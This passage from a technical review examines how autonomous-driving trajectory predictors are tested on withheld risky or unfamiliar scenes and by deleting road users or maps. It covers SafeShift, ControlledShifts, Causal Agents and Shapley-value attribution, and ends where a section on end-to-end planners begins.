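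The team withheld the riskiest 20% of scenes and trained MTR (Motion Transformer), then the leading entry in Waymo's challenge, on the rest. Its minFDE was 1.59 m on both the ordinary validation scenes and the withheld ones, but its collision rate rose from 0.044 to 0.100. The collision rate is the average number of other road users' recorded paths that a predicted path hits. When the team withheld scenes at random instead, the rate barely changed between the two sets.

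The rise in predicted collisions does not necessarily mean that MTR became worse at forecasting, because an error of a given size is more likely to produce a collision where road users are close together, and the withheld scenes probably have less room for error. Even the recorded paths overlapped more often in the withheld scenes, at a rate of 0.017 compared with 0.005. Subtracting these overlaps leaves predicted collision rates of 0.083 and 0.039, so the rate still roughly doubled. The imagined distracted driver contributed little to the result. When the team scored scenes on recorded movement alone, the collision rate rose by 115%, compared with 127% for the full method.

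### Estimating how rare a scene is

Testers can also look for unusual movement without first deciding what makes it dangerous. In *Critical Example Mining for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction using Flow-based Generative Models*, Ding and Zhao (2024) used 2,000 vehicle paths from two American freeways, each with three seconds of history and five seconds of future. They described each path by the speeds, accelerations and gaps of the vehicle and its neighbours, then trained a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable each combination of these values is.

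If $x$ is the history and $z$ the history and future together, their combined score is

$$C = \log p(z) - \lambda \log p(x)$$

A low value means an ordinary beginning led to an unusual outcome, which should be hard to predict. With $\lambda = 1$, the score would estimate the log probability of the future given the history. Ding and Zhao chose $\lambda = 0.5$ because results got worse above that value. They used several methods to pick the most extreme 5% of paths and measured the error of the RA-GAT predictor at five seconds.

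| Paths selected | Error | Compared with all paths |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 4.50 m | |
| Random 5% | 4.30 m | −4% |
| Rarest 5% by history | 6.50 m | +45% |
| 5% with the largest errors from a constant-velocity filter | 8.93 m | +99% |
| Rarest 5% by history and future | 9.23 m | +105% |
| Most extreme 5% by combined score | 9.36 m | +108% |

The selected paths included sudden braking and an abandoned lane change. But the elaborate score was only slightly better than checking where a constant-velocity forecast fails, and it caught only 29% of the paths that RA-GAT predicted worst (the bottom 5%). The four-percentage-point drop for a random selection shows that differences of a few points between samples of 100 paths mean little.

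The three most effective rankings all use the recorded future, so they can help a tester choose scenes afterwards but can't be used in a moving vehicle to detect that its next forecast will be hard. Ding and Zhao also don't describe retraining the predictor without the selected paths, so their experiment shows which paths are difficult, not how well a predictor handles a kind of movement missing from its training.

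Rarity is a weak guide to difficulty. In *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation* (2026), which tests navigation through city streets, only 14% of rare episodes were hard for the model, and only 24% of hard episodes were rare. For trajectory predictors, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, define an unusual path by combining prediction error, collision risk and complexity of movement, because they argue that any single criterion would overlook critical cases. They also point out that a scene that is hard for one model may be easy for another, so a list of hard scenes based on one model's errors may not suit a different model.

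### Comparing several kinds of shift

Because each of these studies chose its own way of splitting the data, their results are hard to compare. In ControlledShifts, published in August 2026, Navarro and colleagues describe all such tests with two functions:

$$c:\mathcal{S}\to\mathcal{E}\qquad f:\mathcal{E}\to\{\text{seen},\text{unseen}\}$$

The characterization function $c$ turns each scene in the dataset $\mathcal{S}$ into a description in $\mathcal{E}$, such as a risk score. The splitting function $f$ uses that description to assign the scene to the seen part, for training and validation, or the unseen part, for testing. A tester can change one function without changing the other. The team built three benchmarks this way from the same Waymo scenes and withheld about 15% of the scenes for testing in each.

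BackgroundAgents counts the road users that human labellers did not mark as influencing the self-driving car. It withholds the scenes with the most of these background road users, then deletes them from the test scenes. Deleting them should not affect a predictor that has learned to ignore them.

EgoSafeShift, the safety-based split described earlier, ranks scenes by a version of the SafeShift score recalculated from the self-driving car's viewpoint. In one withheld scene, several road users cross the car's intended path.

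Environments uses only the map. Its characterization function converts the roads into a graph and describes the graph's shape with a list of numbers. The splitting function groups similar maps and holds out for testing the groups that are most uniform and most distinct from the rest. The held-out maps are long, straight corridors with few crossings, so the test scenes are unfamiliar but not obviously difficult.

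The four main predictors are all transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to combine. They are AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a reduced version of MTR (27.2 million). A fifth predictor, Naive (0.6 million), is the deliberately simple one described earlier. The table shows minFDE in metres on seen validation scenes and then on unseen test scenes.

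| Predictor | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 11.36 → 12.76 (+12%) | 10.96 → 11.29 (+3%) | 8.04 → 7.68 (−5%) |
| AutoBot | 2.63 → 3.34 (+27%) | 2.76 → 3.35 (+21%) | 2.53 → 3.46 (+37%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.43 → 5.45 (+23%) | 3.83 → 4.14 (+8%) | 3.88 → 4.56 (+17%) |
| Wayformer | 2.43 → 2.94 (+21%) | 2.11 → 2.36 (+11%) | 2.72 → 2.93 (+8%) |
| MTR | 3.24 → 3.93 (+21%) | 3.19 → 3.52 (+11%) | 3.24 → 3.49 (+8%) |

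The error increases in the BackgroundAgents column could arise because the test scenes were the most crowded to begin with, or because the testers deleted road users from them. Only an increase caused by the deletions would be evidence that predictors rely on road users they should ignore. Naive's results partly separate the two effects. Naive never receives other road users, so deleting them can't change its forecasts, yet its error rose by 12% compared with the validation scenes. At least part of the increase for the other predictors therefore probably comes from harder scenes.

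The size of that part depends on whether the increases are compared in percentages or in metres. MTR's percentage increase is nine points larger than Naive's, which might be the effect of the deletion. In metres, MTR's error rose by 0.69 and Naive's by 1.39, so MTR has no extra increase to attribute to the deletion. A clearer test would run the same trained predictor on the same crowded scenes twice, with and without the background road users.

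The collision rates on this benchmark are also hard to interpret. MTR's rate fell by 39%, but the deletion left fewer road users to hit, which would lower the rate even if the forecasts were no safer.

Environments gives better evidence that unfamiliarity matters. Naive was slightly more accurate on the withheld corridors than on its validation scenes, so movements there are probably no harder to extrapolate, yet all four transformers were less accurate. On EgoSafeShift, Naive's displacement error hardly changed, but collision rates rose by 8% to 45% for all five predictors. The withheld scenes thus leave less room for error, as in SafeShift.

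Each benchmark had only one training run, which adds some uncertainty. Naive's validation error was 10.6 m with a random split and 8.0 m on Environments. The absence of 15% of the scenes could explain that drop only if those scenes had an average error of about 25 m, but Naive's measured error on them was 7.7 m. The two runs must therefore have produced quite different predictors.

### The quality and stability scores

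Navarro and colleagues condense these results into two scores. For each error measure $m$, they divide a reference's error by the predictor's error, so a ratio above 1 means that the predictor did better than the reference. The score for one benchmark is

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\times\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}$$

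where $\mathcal{M}$ contains minADE, minFDE, a version of minFDE that penalises low confidence in the best path, the miss rate and the collision rate. For quality, the reference is Naive on the same benchmark. For stability, it is the same predictor trained and tested with a random split. Averaging the published scores over the three benchmarks gives:

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
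| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The least accurate predictor is the most stable, which is why the team reports both scores. A weak predictor has little accuracy to lose.

Stability does not measure only the loss of accuracy on unseen scenes, however. On EgoSafeShift, Wayformer's stability for minFDE is

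$$\sqrt{\frac{2.306}{2.113}\times\frac{2.327}{2.356}} = 1.04$$

This is above 1, although its error rose by 11% from the seen to the unseen scenes. The testers had removed the risky scenes from its seen set, which made that set easier than the one in the random split, and this difference in difficulty more than offset the 11% rise.

The combined quality score can also mask a safety problem. Wayformer's quality on EgoSafeShift is 3.26, but it scores about 0.87 on collision rate alone, which is worse than Naive. The average is high mainly because its minFDE ratio is about 5. Anyone choosing a predictor for safety would need the separate collision rates as well as the combined score.

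### Separating hard scenes from unfamiliar ones

In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) criticise splits based on a single score because the score mixes many attributes. They gave each road user in a sample of about 500,000 Waymo paths two labels. One describes the road user's own situation, including speed, lane and nearby signs, and the other its relation to surrounding road users, including how fast they are closing in.

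In the closed-world test, each scene combines two labels that occur in training but never together. For example, the training data might include cars approaching a stop sign and cars with a close follower, but no car in both situations. In the open-world test, at least one of the labels is absent from training. Both sets of test scenes were about 20% harder than their validation scenes, as measured by the error of a simple constant-velocity filter. The team also averaged errors across difficulty classes so that easy scenes would not dominate the results.

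MTR's errors rose by an average of 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test. Since difficulty increased by a similar amount in both, the extra 9.7 points in the open-world test are probably due to unfamiliar scenes. The comparison is not exact, because the two tests use different training scenes.

Testing a predictor on withheld scenes doesn't show which feature caused a particular error. Suppose it fails in scenes where a car brakes hard behind a lorry. It may have failed because it didn't use the lorry's motion, or because the scenes had higher speeds, shorter gaps or an unusual road layout. Sorting the failures can suggest an explanation, but testers have to change one feature of the same scene to check it.

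### The choice of risk formula

A serious objection to risk-based tests is that the choice of formula determines which scenes count as dangerous. For example, suppose one car is closing on a slower vehicle at 10 m/s with a gap of 20 m, and another at 4 m/s with a gap of 6 m. Time to collision is 2 s for the first car and 1.5 s for the second, so the second looks more dangerous. But the constant braking needed to avoid a crash, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap, is 2.5 m/s² for the first car and 1.3 m/s² for the second, so by this measure the first looks more dangerous. If a formula adds the two measures, the ranking depends on the weight given to each.

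*ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for computing such scores. The toolkit leaves many of these choices to the tester. It gives extra weight to encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, caps extreme values, and adjusts thresholds and weights to each dataset. A high score therefore means that a scene is risky compared with others in the same dataset.

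In ControlledShifts, the test sets of BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share only 1% of their combined scenes, while two random selections of 15% of scenes would share about 8%. Crowded scenes thus appear among the riskiest less often than chance would predict. The risk formula may explain this. It divides a scene's total score by the number of road users scored, so a dangerous encounter between two cars may count for less on a busy street.

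Different definitions of danger also select different scenes from the same road. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) searched five-second freeway scenes in three ways. A search for times to collision below 1.5 s flagged 3,507 scenes, a statistical search for unusual physical measurements flagged 2,835, and a search for large prediction errors flagged 2,832. Only 1,713 scenes were flagged by all three. In one scene found through prediction errors, a car drifted sideways and the driver behind braked abruptly, but the time to collision never fell below 1.5 s.

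Comparing each formula with crash data would show which one works best, but ordinary recordings contain very few crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that countless events with a time to collision below 1.5 s end safely, and that researchers have no agreed threshold for danger outside very low values. It considers such measures reliable for ranking events by severity but not for calculating the risk of a crash. This supports using them to choose test scenes, but a withheld tail of 15% or 20% will include many scenes that were busy rather than dangerous.

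Imagining that a driver fails to react finds more hidden danger, but it may flag too many scenes. Navarro, Duan and colleagues tested this change on one road user at a time in 5,000 scenes from each of three datasets. In over half of the scenes from every dataset, at least one such change raised the risk score enough to count as hidden danger.

The test still compares the predictor's forecast with the recorded ending. In the example of the stationary queue, the imagined collision can raise the scene's score, but the correct forecast remains a car that brakes gently and stops 3.75 m short. The test therefore shows whether the model predicts that a careful driver will brake, but not whether it can recognise a driver who won't.

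## Tests that delete road users or the map from a scene

To find out which parts of the input a forecast depends on, testers delete a road user or the map from a recorded scene, rerun the same trained model and compare the two forecasts.

### What a deletion should do

A tester needs to delete both relevant and irrelevant road users to interpret the result of either deletion. Suppose a car follows a braking lorry while another car stands in a car park 60 m away. Deleting the parked car should not change the forecast for the moving car, but deleting the lorry should, because the moving car's driver no longer has a reason to slow down.

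| | Deleting the lorry changes the forecast | Deleting the lorry changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Deleting the parked car changes nothing** | The model relies on the lorry only | The model ignores both vehicles |
| **Deleting the parked car changes the forecast** | The model relies on both vehicles | The model relies on the parked car only |

A predictor that ignores all other road users would forecast a collision with the lorry, but it gets a perfect score on the parked-car test, as Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues point out in *Curb Your Attention* (2024).

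If the tester deletes the parked car, the recorded path is still the right answer, so the tester can measure the new forecast's error against it as usual. After deleting the lorry, the tester can check only that the forecast changes in a sensible direction, because nobody knows what the driver would have done without it.

### Shapley values

A test that deletes one road user at a time can miss critical ones. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Removing either one has no effect because the other is still in the way.

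Shapley values avoid this problem by testing every combination. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the $n$ neighbours (the other road users in the scene), and $v(S)$ is the model's error when its input contains only the neighbours in the set $S$. The Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

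where $N$ is the set of all neighbours. The bracket is the change in error when neighbour $i$ joins the set. The fraction weights the sets so that every order of adding neighbours counts equally. With two neighbours, A and B, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[v(A)-v(\varnothing)]+\tfrac12\,[v(A,B)-v(B)]$$

The table gives invented errors for two scenes. In one, A and B are the two pedestrians. In the other, A is a braking lorry ahead of the target and B is a cyclist on a separate path.

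| Neighbours in the input | Error with two pedestrians | Error with lorry and cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 m | 3.0 m |
| A only | 1 m | 1.0 m |
| B only | 1 m | 3.4 m |
| Both | 1 m | 1.6 m |

Each pedestrian's value is ½(1 − 8) + ½(1 − 1) = −3.5 m, so the 7 m reduction is split equally between them. The lorry's value is ½(1.0 − 3.0) + ½(1.6 − 3.4) = −1.9 m, and the cyclist's is ½(3.4 − 3.0) + ½(1.6 − 1.0) = +0.5 m. A negative value means that the neighbour reduces the error, so the lorry reduces it and the cyclist increases it. Their values add up to −1.4 m, which is the error with both neighbours minus the error with neither.

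The number of combinations doubles with each extra neighbour, so a scene with 20 neighbours would take over a million runs of the model. Testers therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders of the neighbours.

Shapley values calculated from errors measure how useful a neighbour is to the forecast, which is not quite the same as how much the model relies on that neighbour. If deleting a cyclist moves the forecast from 1 m left of the true position to 1 m right of it, the error stays at 1 m even though the model relies on the cyclist. A value of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores a neighbour.

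### Predictors that gained little from their neighbours

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used Shapley values to test whether predictors benefit from information about other road users. Replacing a deleted feature with zeros or an average still gives the model a signal, so they compared each scene with one in which a neighbour was absent, which they created by cutting the link between neighbour and target inside the model. The target's own past can't be absent, so they replaced it with the track of a stationary road user.

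Neighbours differ from scene to scene, so averaging over "neighbour 3" would make no sense. Makansi and colleagues instead took the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged its contribution over all scenes. They counted helpful contributions as positive and called the result the social interaction score:

$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_j \phi_j\Bigr]$$

As a check, they added a random neighbour, copied from another scene or another time. A robust model should gain nothing from it.

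They tested four predictors on three common benchmarks: ETH-UCY (pedestrians), the Stanford Drone Dataset (pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and cars on a university campus) and nuScenes. On all three, the target's past made by far the largest contribution. The social interaction score was close to zero and almost the same as the contribution of a random neighbour.

In SportVU, a dataset of tracked players and balls from NBA games, real neighbours by contrast contributed much more to the forecast than random ones. In one counter-attack, three players and the ball all helped the forecast, while the target player's own past mattered relatively little. Each cell in the table shows minADE with all neighbours and then with none. Only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

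| Predictor | ETH-UCY | Stanford Drone | nuScenes | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | | | |
| PECNet | | 9.29 → 9.28 | | 7.95 → 9.78 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 1.35 → 1.35 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 4.86 → 6.62 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 → 0.30 | 1.39 → 1.39 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 4.78 → 7.49 |

Trajectron++Edge is the team's own variant of Trajectron++, with a separate link to each neighbour. Its error on the basketball data rose by 57% without neighbours, compared with 36% for the original.

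Makansi and colleagues conclude that the target's past is the only feature these models use on the three benchmarks. The near-zero score supports this fairly well, because it is the largest of several noisy values, which tends to be above zero by chance. But all these tests measure error, so they show that neighbours didn't improve the predictions, and a model could still have reacted to them in ways that didn't help. Social-STGCNN is a small exception. Removing neighbours raised its negative log-likelihood on ETH-UCY from −1.05 to −0.95, so it did make some use of them.

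The basketball result suggests that the model designs can learn interactions when the data contain enough of them. It doesn't show whether the benchmarks contain too few interactions or the models failed to learn the ones present. Makansi and colleagues acknowledge that a neighbour can have a small Shapley value and still have a real influence. A small value indicates a failure only if the tester already knows that the neighbour matters.

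### Deleting road users that people judged irrelevant

Roelofs and colleagues had five labellers watch each 20-second recording in the validation set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in the self-driving car's place. The team told labellers to include a road user if they were unsure. Road users marked by at least one labeller were called causal, and the rest non-causal.

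On average, only 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Causal road users averaged 28 m from the car, compared with 49 m for all road users, and cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians. Navarro and colleagues later used the causal labels to build their BackgroundAgents benchmark.

The team tested three predictors, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, on forecasts of the self-driving car's own path. They made four versions of each scene by deleting:

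- all non-causal road users
- a random selection of non-causal road users, as many as there were causal ones
- all stationary road users, whether causal or not
- all causal road users

The average error hardly moved. When the team deleted all non-causal road users, MultiPath++'s minADE rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, or 5%. This average hides much larger changes in individual scenes, because the error fell in 43% of them. If one scene's error rises from 1.0 m to 1.5 m and another's falls from 1.0 m to 0.5 m, the average change is zero although both forecasts have changed. Roelofs and colleagues therefore averaged the size of the change and ignored its direction:

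$$\mathrm{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\mathrm{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of scenes. For MultiPath++, Abs(Δ) was 0.141 m and the average rise was 0.019 m. Increases therefore contributed 0.080 m to Abs(Δ) and decreases 0.061 m, so the decreases offset about three quarters of the increases in the average.

The main result of *Causal Agents* is that deleting all non-causal road users changes minADE by 25% to 38%. This percentage is Abs(Δ) divided by the original minADE, so it counts decreases in error as well as increases. The table gives this measure for each deletion, for models trained to predict only the self-driving car.

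| Road users deleted | MultiPath++ | SceneTransformer | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All non-causal | 37.5% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| Non-causal, as many as causal | 16.4% | 9.3% | 10.6% |
| All stationary | 25.0% | 17.3% | 13.9% |
| All causal | 40.6% | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Deleting all non-causal road users changed the errors almost as much as deleting all causal ones, but it removed nearly seven times as many road users, since only 13% were causal. When the team deleted equal numbers from each group, deleting causal road users had nearly three times the effect, averaged over all the models tested. The predictors were therefore more sensitive to causal road users than to non-causal ones, though the difference was smaller than it should be.

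Dividing by the original error can also make an inaccurate model look robust. A version of MultiPath++ trained to predict all road users had an Abs(Δ) of 0.226 m, compared with 0.141 m for the version trained on the self-driving car alone. But its percentage was lower, at 25.1%, because its original error was much larger, at 0.900 m.

In most scenes, minADE changed by less than 0.1 m, but in a few it changed by more than 1 m, and by as much as 8 m. In some of those few, the new forecast turned right in the middle of a straight road, or slowed down although the road had become emptier. Such forecasts may not raise minADE if another of the six predicted paths stays close to the true one, so Roelofs and colleagues also divided the ground into half-metre squares and measured how far the paths predicted before and after the deletion overlapped. Deleting a few non-causal road users again had the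 least effect.

The team suggests that models may overfit, for example by learning from the number of cars in a distant car park, or may infer where the road is from other vehicles instead of from the map. It also suggests that models may fail because the emptied scenes are unlike anything in their training data.

The experiments fit more than one of these explanations. MultiPath++ became less sensitive as its training data grew, from 37.0% with a tenth of the data to 25.1% with all of it. Randomly deleting stationary road users during training cut Abs(Δ) from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and improved accuracy. This could have stopped the model from relying on parked cars, or just trained it on emptier scenes. Deleting labelled non-causal road users during training helped less, reducing the percentage only from 38.0% to 37.0%.

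### Objections to the labels and to deletion

The labels are partly a matter of opinion. Of the road users labelled causal, 24% got a vote from only one of the five labellers. Because one vote was enough for the causal label, most of the doubtful cases are probably in the causal group, where they weaken the effect of deleting it. The non-causal group should be cleaner, but with so many road users getting only one vote, a sixth labeller would probably have marked a few more as causal.

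Labellers also didn't have to consider indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car behind a queue of five cars. If the front car brakes, the cars behind it can end up braking in turn, but the team expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead of the self-driving car as causal. The other four count as non-causal, even though a real driver might behave differently if they weren't there.

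Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) also make this objection in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, and add that the labellers judged road users one at a time, while the test deletes them together. A driver may not care about any single pedestrian in a crowd but still drive faster if the whole crowd disappears. In that case a changed forecast would be correct, but Abs(Δ) would count it as a fault.

To measure the true effects, Rahimi and colleagues simulated crowds of pedestrians and reran each scene without one of them. If $y$ is the target's path in the full scene and $y_{-i}$ its path without neighbour $i$, the true effect of that neighbour is the average distance between the two paths:

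$$\mathcal{E}_i=\lVert y-y_{-i}\rVert$$

The target often changed its path when more than two neighbours were deleted together, even if deleting any one of them alone was harmless. This supports the objection to group deletion, at least for simulated pedestrians who follow fixed rules for avoiding one another.

The team then measured how far six predictors misjudged the effect of each neighbour. In the simulator's units of distance, the average error was 0.02 to 0.05 for non-causal neighbours and 0.33 to 0.72 for those with a direct influence. This comparison doesn't establish Rahimi and colleagues' conclusion that predictors already largely resist irrelevant neighbours. They defined non-causal neighbours as those with a true effect below 0.02, so a model that ignored every neighbour would misjudge the non-causal ones by less than 0.02 and do better than all six predictors. The results better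 support the paper's other conclusion, that predictors react too weakly to neighbours who matter. Most of one model's estimated effects were lower than the true ones, especially for neighbours who acted through somebody else.

Even a correctly labelled deletion can produce a scene that would not occur on the road. Suppose a car has stopped at a crossing for a pedestrian. If a tester deletes the pedestrian, the car is left standing in the road for no visible reason. A good predictor might then treat it as parked or broken down and forecast that the car behind will go round it. Deleting a road user from a recording removes its track but leaves everyone else's reactions to it, whereas a simulator can recalculate those reactions.

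### Sensitivity in newer predictors

Later teams repeated the non-causal deletion on newer models. Ahmadi and colleagues measured a change of 21.5% for MTR and 9.9% for their own model, CRiTIC, which uses a separate network to estimate which road users influence each other and suppresses information from the rest. CRiTIC achieved the 9.9% when it kept only 4% of the possible links between road users, and its minADE at that setting was 0.389 m, compared with 0.339 m for MTR. Keeping 20% of the links improved CRiTIC's minADE to 0.362 m but raised the change to 16.0%.

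This comparison covers only non-causal deletions, so it doesn't show whether CRiTIC still reacts to the road users it should react to. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) tested both causal and non-causal deletions on MTR and on EDA, another transformer. Deleting causal road users changed MTR's errors by 61.7% and EDA's by 72.7%. Deleting non-causal ones changed them by 12.7% and 17.0%.

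Both models therefore reacted more than four times as strongly to deleting the causal group, although that group is much smaller. The three predictors in *Causal Agents* reacted about equally to the two groups. MTR's figure for non-causal deletions was 21.5% in one study and 12.7% in the other, so the percentage also depends on how a team trains the model.

### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost and colleagues also computed a Shapley value for each neighbour, based on negative log-likelihood. They called neighbours that improved the forecast "Super Agents" and those that made it worse "Confounding Agents". They then ran each predictor with all neighbours, with only the Super Agents, and with none. The table gives minADE in metres.

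| Predictor | Dataset | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

(BeTop forecasts two road users jointly, and both stay in the scene throughout.)

For QEANet, the helpful neighbours alone reduced the error by 0.155 m, and adding the others raised it by 0.092 m, cancelling 59% of the reduction. When the team added neighbours in order from most helpful to most harmful, the error first fell and then rose. The rise was much smaller on scenes from the training set, which suggests that the model had overfitted to irrelevant neighbours.

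Jost and colleagues describe this near-cancellation as a general flaw in trajectory predictors, but their Waymo results support that claim less well. For MTR, harmful neighbours cancelled only 0.005 m of a 0.198 m gain, or about 3%. The share was similar for EDA and about a quarter for BeTop. nuScenes is a much smaller dataset, so overfitting could explain some of the difference.

The team then trained QEANet five times, changing only the random starting point, and recorded how many of the five models found each neighbour helpful:

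$$r_i=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}[\phi_{i,j}<0]$$

Here $\phi_{i,j}$ is the value of neighbour $i$ for model $j$. If each model's result were a coin toss, all five would agree on one neighbour in 16, and the actual agreement was close to that. Running a single trained model five times gave consistent results, so the disagreement comes from training.

This result is worrying for anyone who wants to know what a predictor has learned, because two models with nearly the same accuracy may depend on different road users. But $r_i$ counts only the sign of each value, so a distant parked car with a value of −0.001 in one model and +0.001 in another would count as a full disagreement. The models could agree well on the few neighbours that matter most even if their agreement over all neighbours is near random. Counting only neighbours with large values would test this.

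For MTR, road users that human labelers marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to be helpful, and those marked as non-causal matched the random baseline. So although removing causal road users changes MTR's forecast a lot, their presence often makes the forecast worse.

### Two readings of a small average effect

Deleting all neighbours can make little difference to a predictor's average error, as with Trajectron++ and QEANet on nuScenes. This could be because predictors don't use their neighbours, as Makansi and colleagues concluded, or because they use them so inconsistently that the good and bad effects largely cancel, as Jost and colleagues conclude.

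Values for individual neighbours can distinguish the two explanations. If a model ignores its neighbours, all the values are near zero. If effects cancel, the values show some neighbours clearly helping the prediction and others clearly harming it. The social interaction score takes the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, so it would have detected helpful neighbours, but it was near zero. It can't detect harmful neighbours, because taking the maximum leaves them out.

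Both teams may be right about the models they tested, since Makansi and colleagues studied predictors from 2020 and QEANet dates from 2024. The data also matter. Removing neighbours raised MTR's error on Waymo's interaction-rich recordings by 28%, which is more like the basketball result than the earlier nuScenes one. Some of that increase may occur because an empty road is unfamiliar to a model trained on traffic. Ettinger and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new network for each set of inputs.

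### Choosing neighbours after seeing the answer

Jost and colleagues acknowledge that they need the true path to identify the helpful neighbours. The "helpful only" condition would therefore look better than the others even if neighbours had only random effects.

Suppose that a predictor without neighbours misses the true position by 1 m. Two neighbours carry no information, but each pushes the forecast 0.5 m towards the truth or away from it with equal probability, and the pushes add up. A neighbour that pushes the forecast towards the truth has a Shapley value of −0.5 m, and one that pushes it away has a value of +0.5 m, so a tester would keep the first and delete the second.

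| Pushes | Probability | Error with none | Error with both | Error with helpful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towards the truth | 1/4 | 1 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| One towards, one away | 1/2 | 1 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| Both away | 1/4 | 1 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Average | | 1 m | 1 m | 0.5 m |

Choosing which neighbours to delete after seeing the true path halves the error, even though the neighbours are useless for prediction. Repeated runs of the same model wouldn't expose the problem, because the true path and each neighbour's push on the prediction would stay the same. Separately trained models would have different random pushes, so the neighbours that seem to help would differ between models. Jost and colleagues observed this combination in QEANet.

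QEANet's neighbours do provide some real information, however, because the model was 0.063 m more accurate with all of them than with none, and that comparison involves no selection. Keeping only the helpful neighbours improved accuracy by a further 0.092 m. This is an upper limit on what a better model could gain by ignoring the same neighbours, and an unknown part of it is luck. A fairer test would learn a rule for choosing neighbours from their past motion, then apply it to new scenes without looking at the true paths.

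### The information bottleneck

Jost and colleagues tried a remedy that works without the true path at test time. A conditional information bottleneck is an extra module that compresses what the model knows about the neighbours before it makes a forecast. If $X_1$ is the information about the neighbours, $X_2$ the target's own motion, $Y$ its future path and $T$ the compressed summary, training minimises

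$$\mathcal{L}=-I(Y;T\mid X_2)+\beta\,I(X_1;T\mid X_2)$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the summary for information about the future that the target's own motion doesn't reveal. The second penalises all the information the summary retains about the neighbours, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In principle, the module should discard a parked car that reveals nothing about the future and keep a braking lorry.

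The gains were small. QEANet's minADE improved from 1.053 m to 1.042 m, about an eighth of the gap between its error with all neighbours and its error with only the helpful ones. Its minADE improved by a similar amount when the scene had no neighbours, so better use of neighbours can't be the main reason for the gain. In the main accuracy test on Waymo data, MTR improved from 0.673 m to 0.664 m and EDA from 0.654 m to 0.640 m. LAformer and BeTop became less accurate.

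The module reduced MTR's sensitivity to non-causal deletions from 12.7% to 11.6%, but it also reduced sensitivity to causal deletions, from 61.7% to 58.1%. A model that had learned to distinguish causal from non-causal road users would become less sensitive to non-causal deletions without becoming less sensitive to causal ones. Agreement between training runs also stayed low. Jost and colleagues accept that the bottleneck doesn't give a model a way to make this distinction between road users.

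### Removing the map

Testers can delete the map in the same way. *Beyond ADE and FDE* tested one predictor, AgentFormer, on about 9,000 nuScenes samples, with two seconds of history and a three-second forecast. Without the map, ADE rose from 1.86 m to 1.98 m, or 6%, and FDE rose from 3.89 m to 4.21 m. *Mind the map!* (2023) cites an earlier finding that another predictor's performance fell by 10% without an informative map, and that the performance of others fell further.

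A map is relevant to where a car will go, so a predictor that did equally well without one was probably not using it. The rise in error therefore does not by itself show what *Beyond ADE and FDE* describes as a dangerous over-reliance on maps. The rise still matters where a vehicle's map is missing or out of date, such as at roadworks.

The paper also misreports how much removing the map increased the error on curved roads. In the text, the error rises from 1.95 m to 2.42 m, or about 24%, but in the table it rises from 2.26 m to 2.43 m. The 1.95 m figure is the error on straight roads without a map. The correct increase is about 7% on both curved and straight roads.

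Roelofs and colleagues suggested that models use other vehicles to work out where the road is. If AgentFormer did this, removing the map should increase its error less in busy scenes, where more vehicles trace out the lanes. In the same experiment, removing the map raised its error by 8% in scenes with a single road user and by 9% in scenes with nine or more. The comparison is rough because these groups contain different roads and traffic, but it gives no sign that AgentFormer used neighbouring vehicles in place of the map.

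## Tests of end-to-end planners and of features inside a model

An end-to-end planner works from camera images, so testers can't remove a road user by deleting its track. Instead, they blank or swap the images, change the speed the planner receives, plant a misleading cue in the training images, or alter the planner's internal features.

### Planning without cameras

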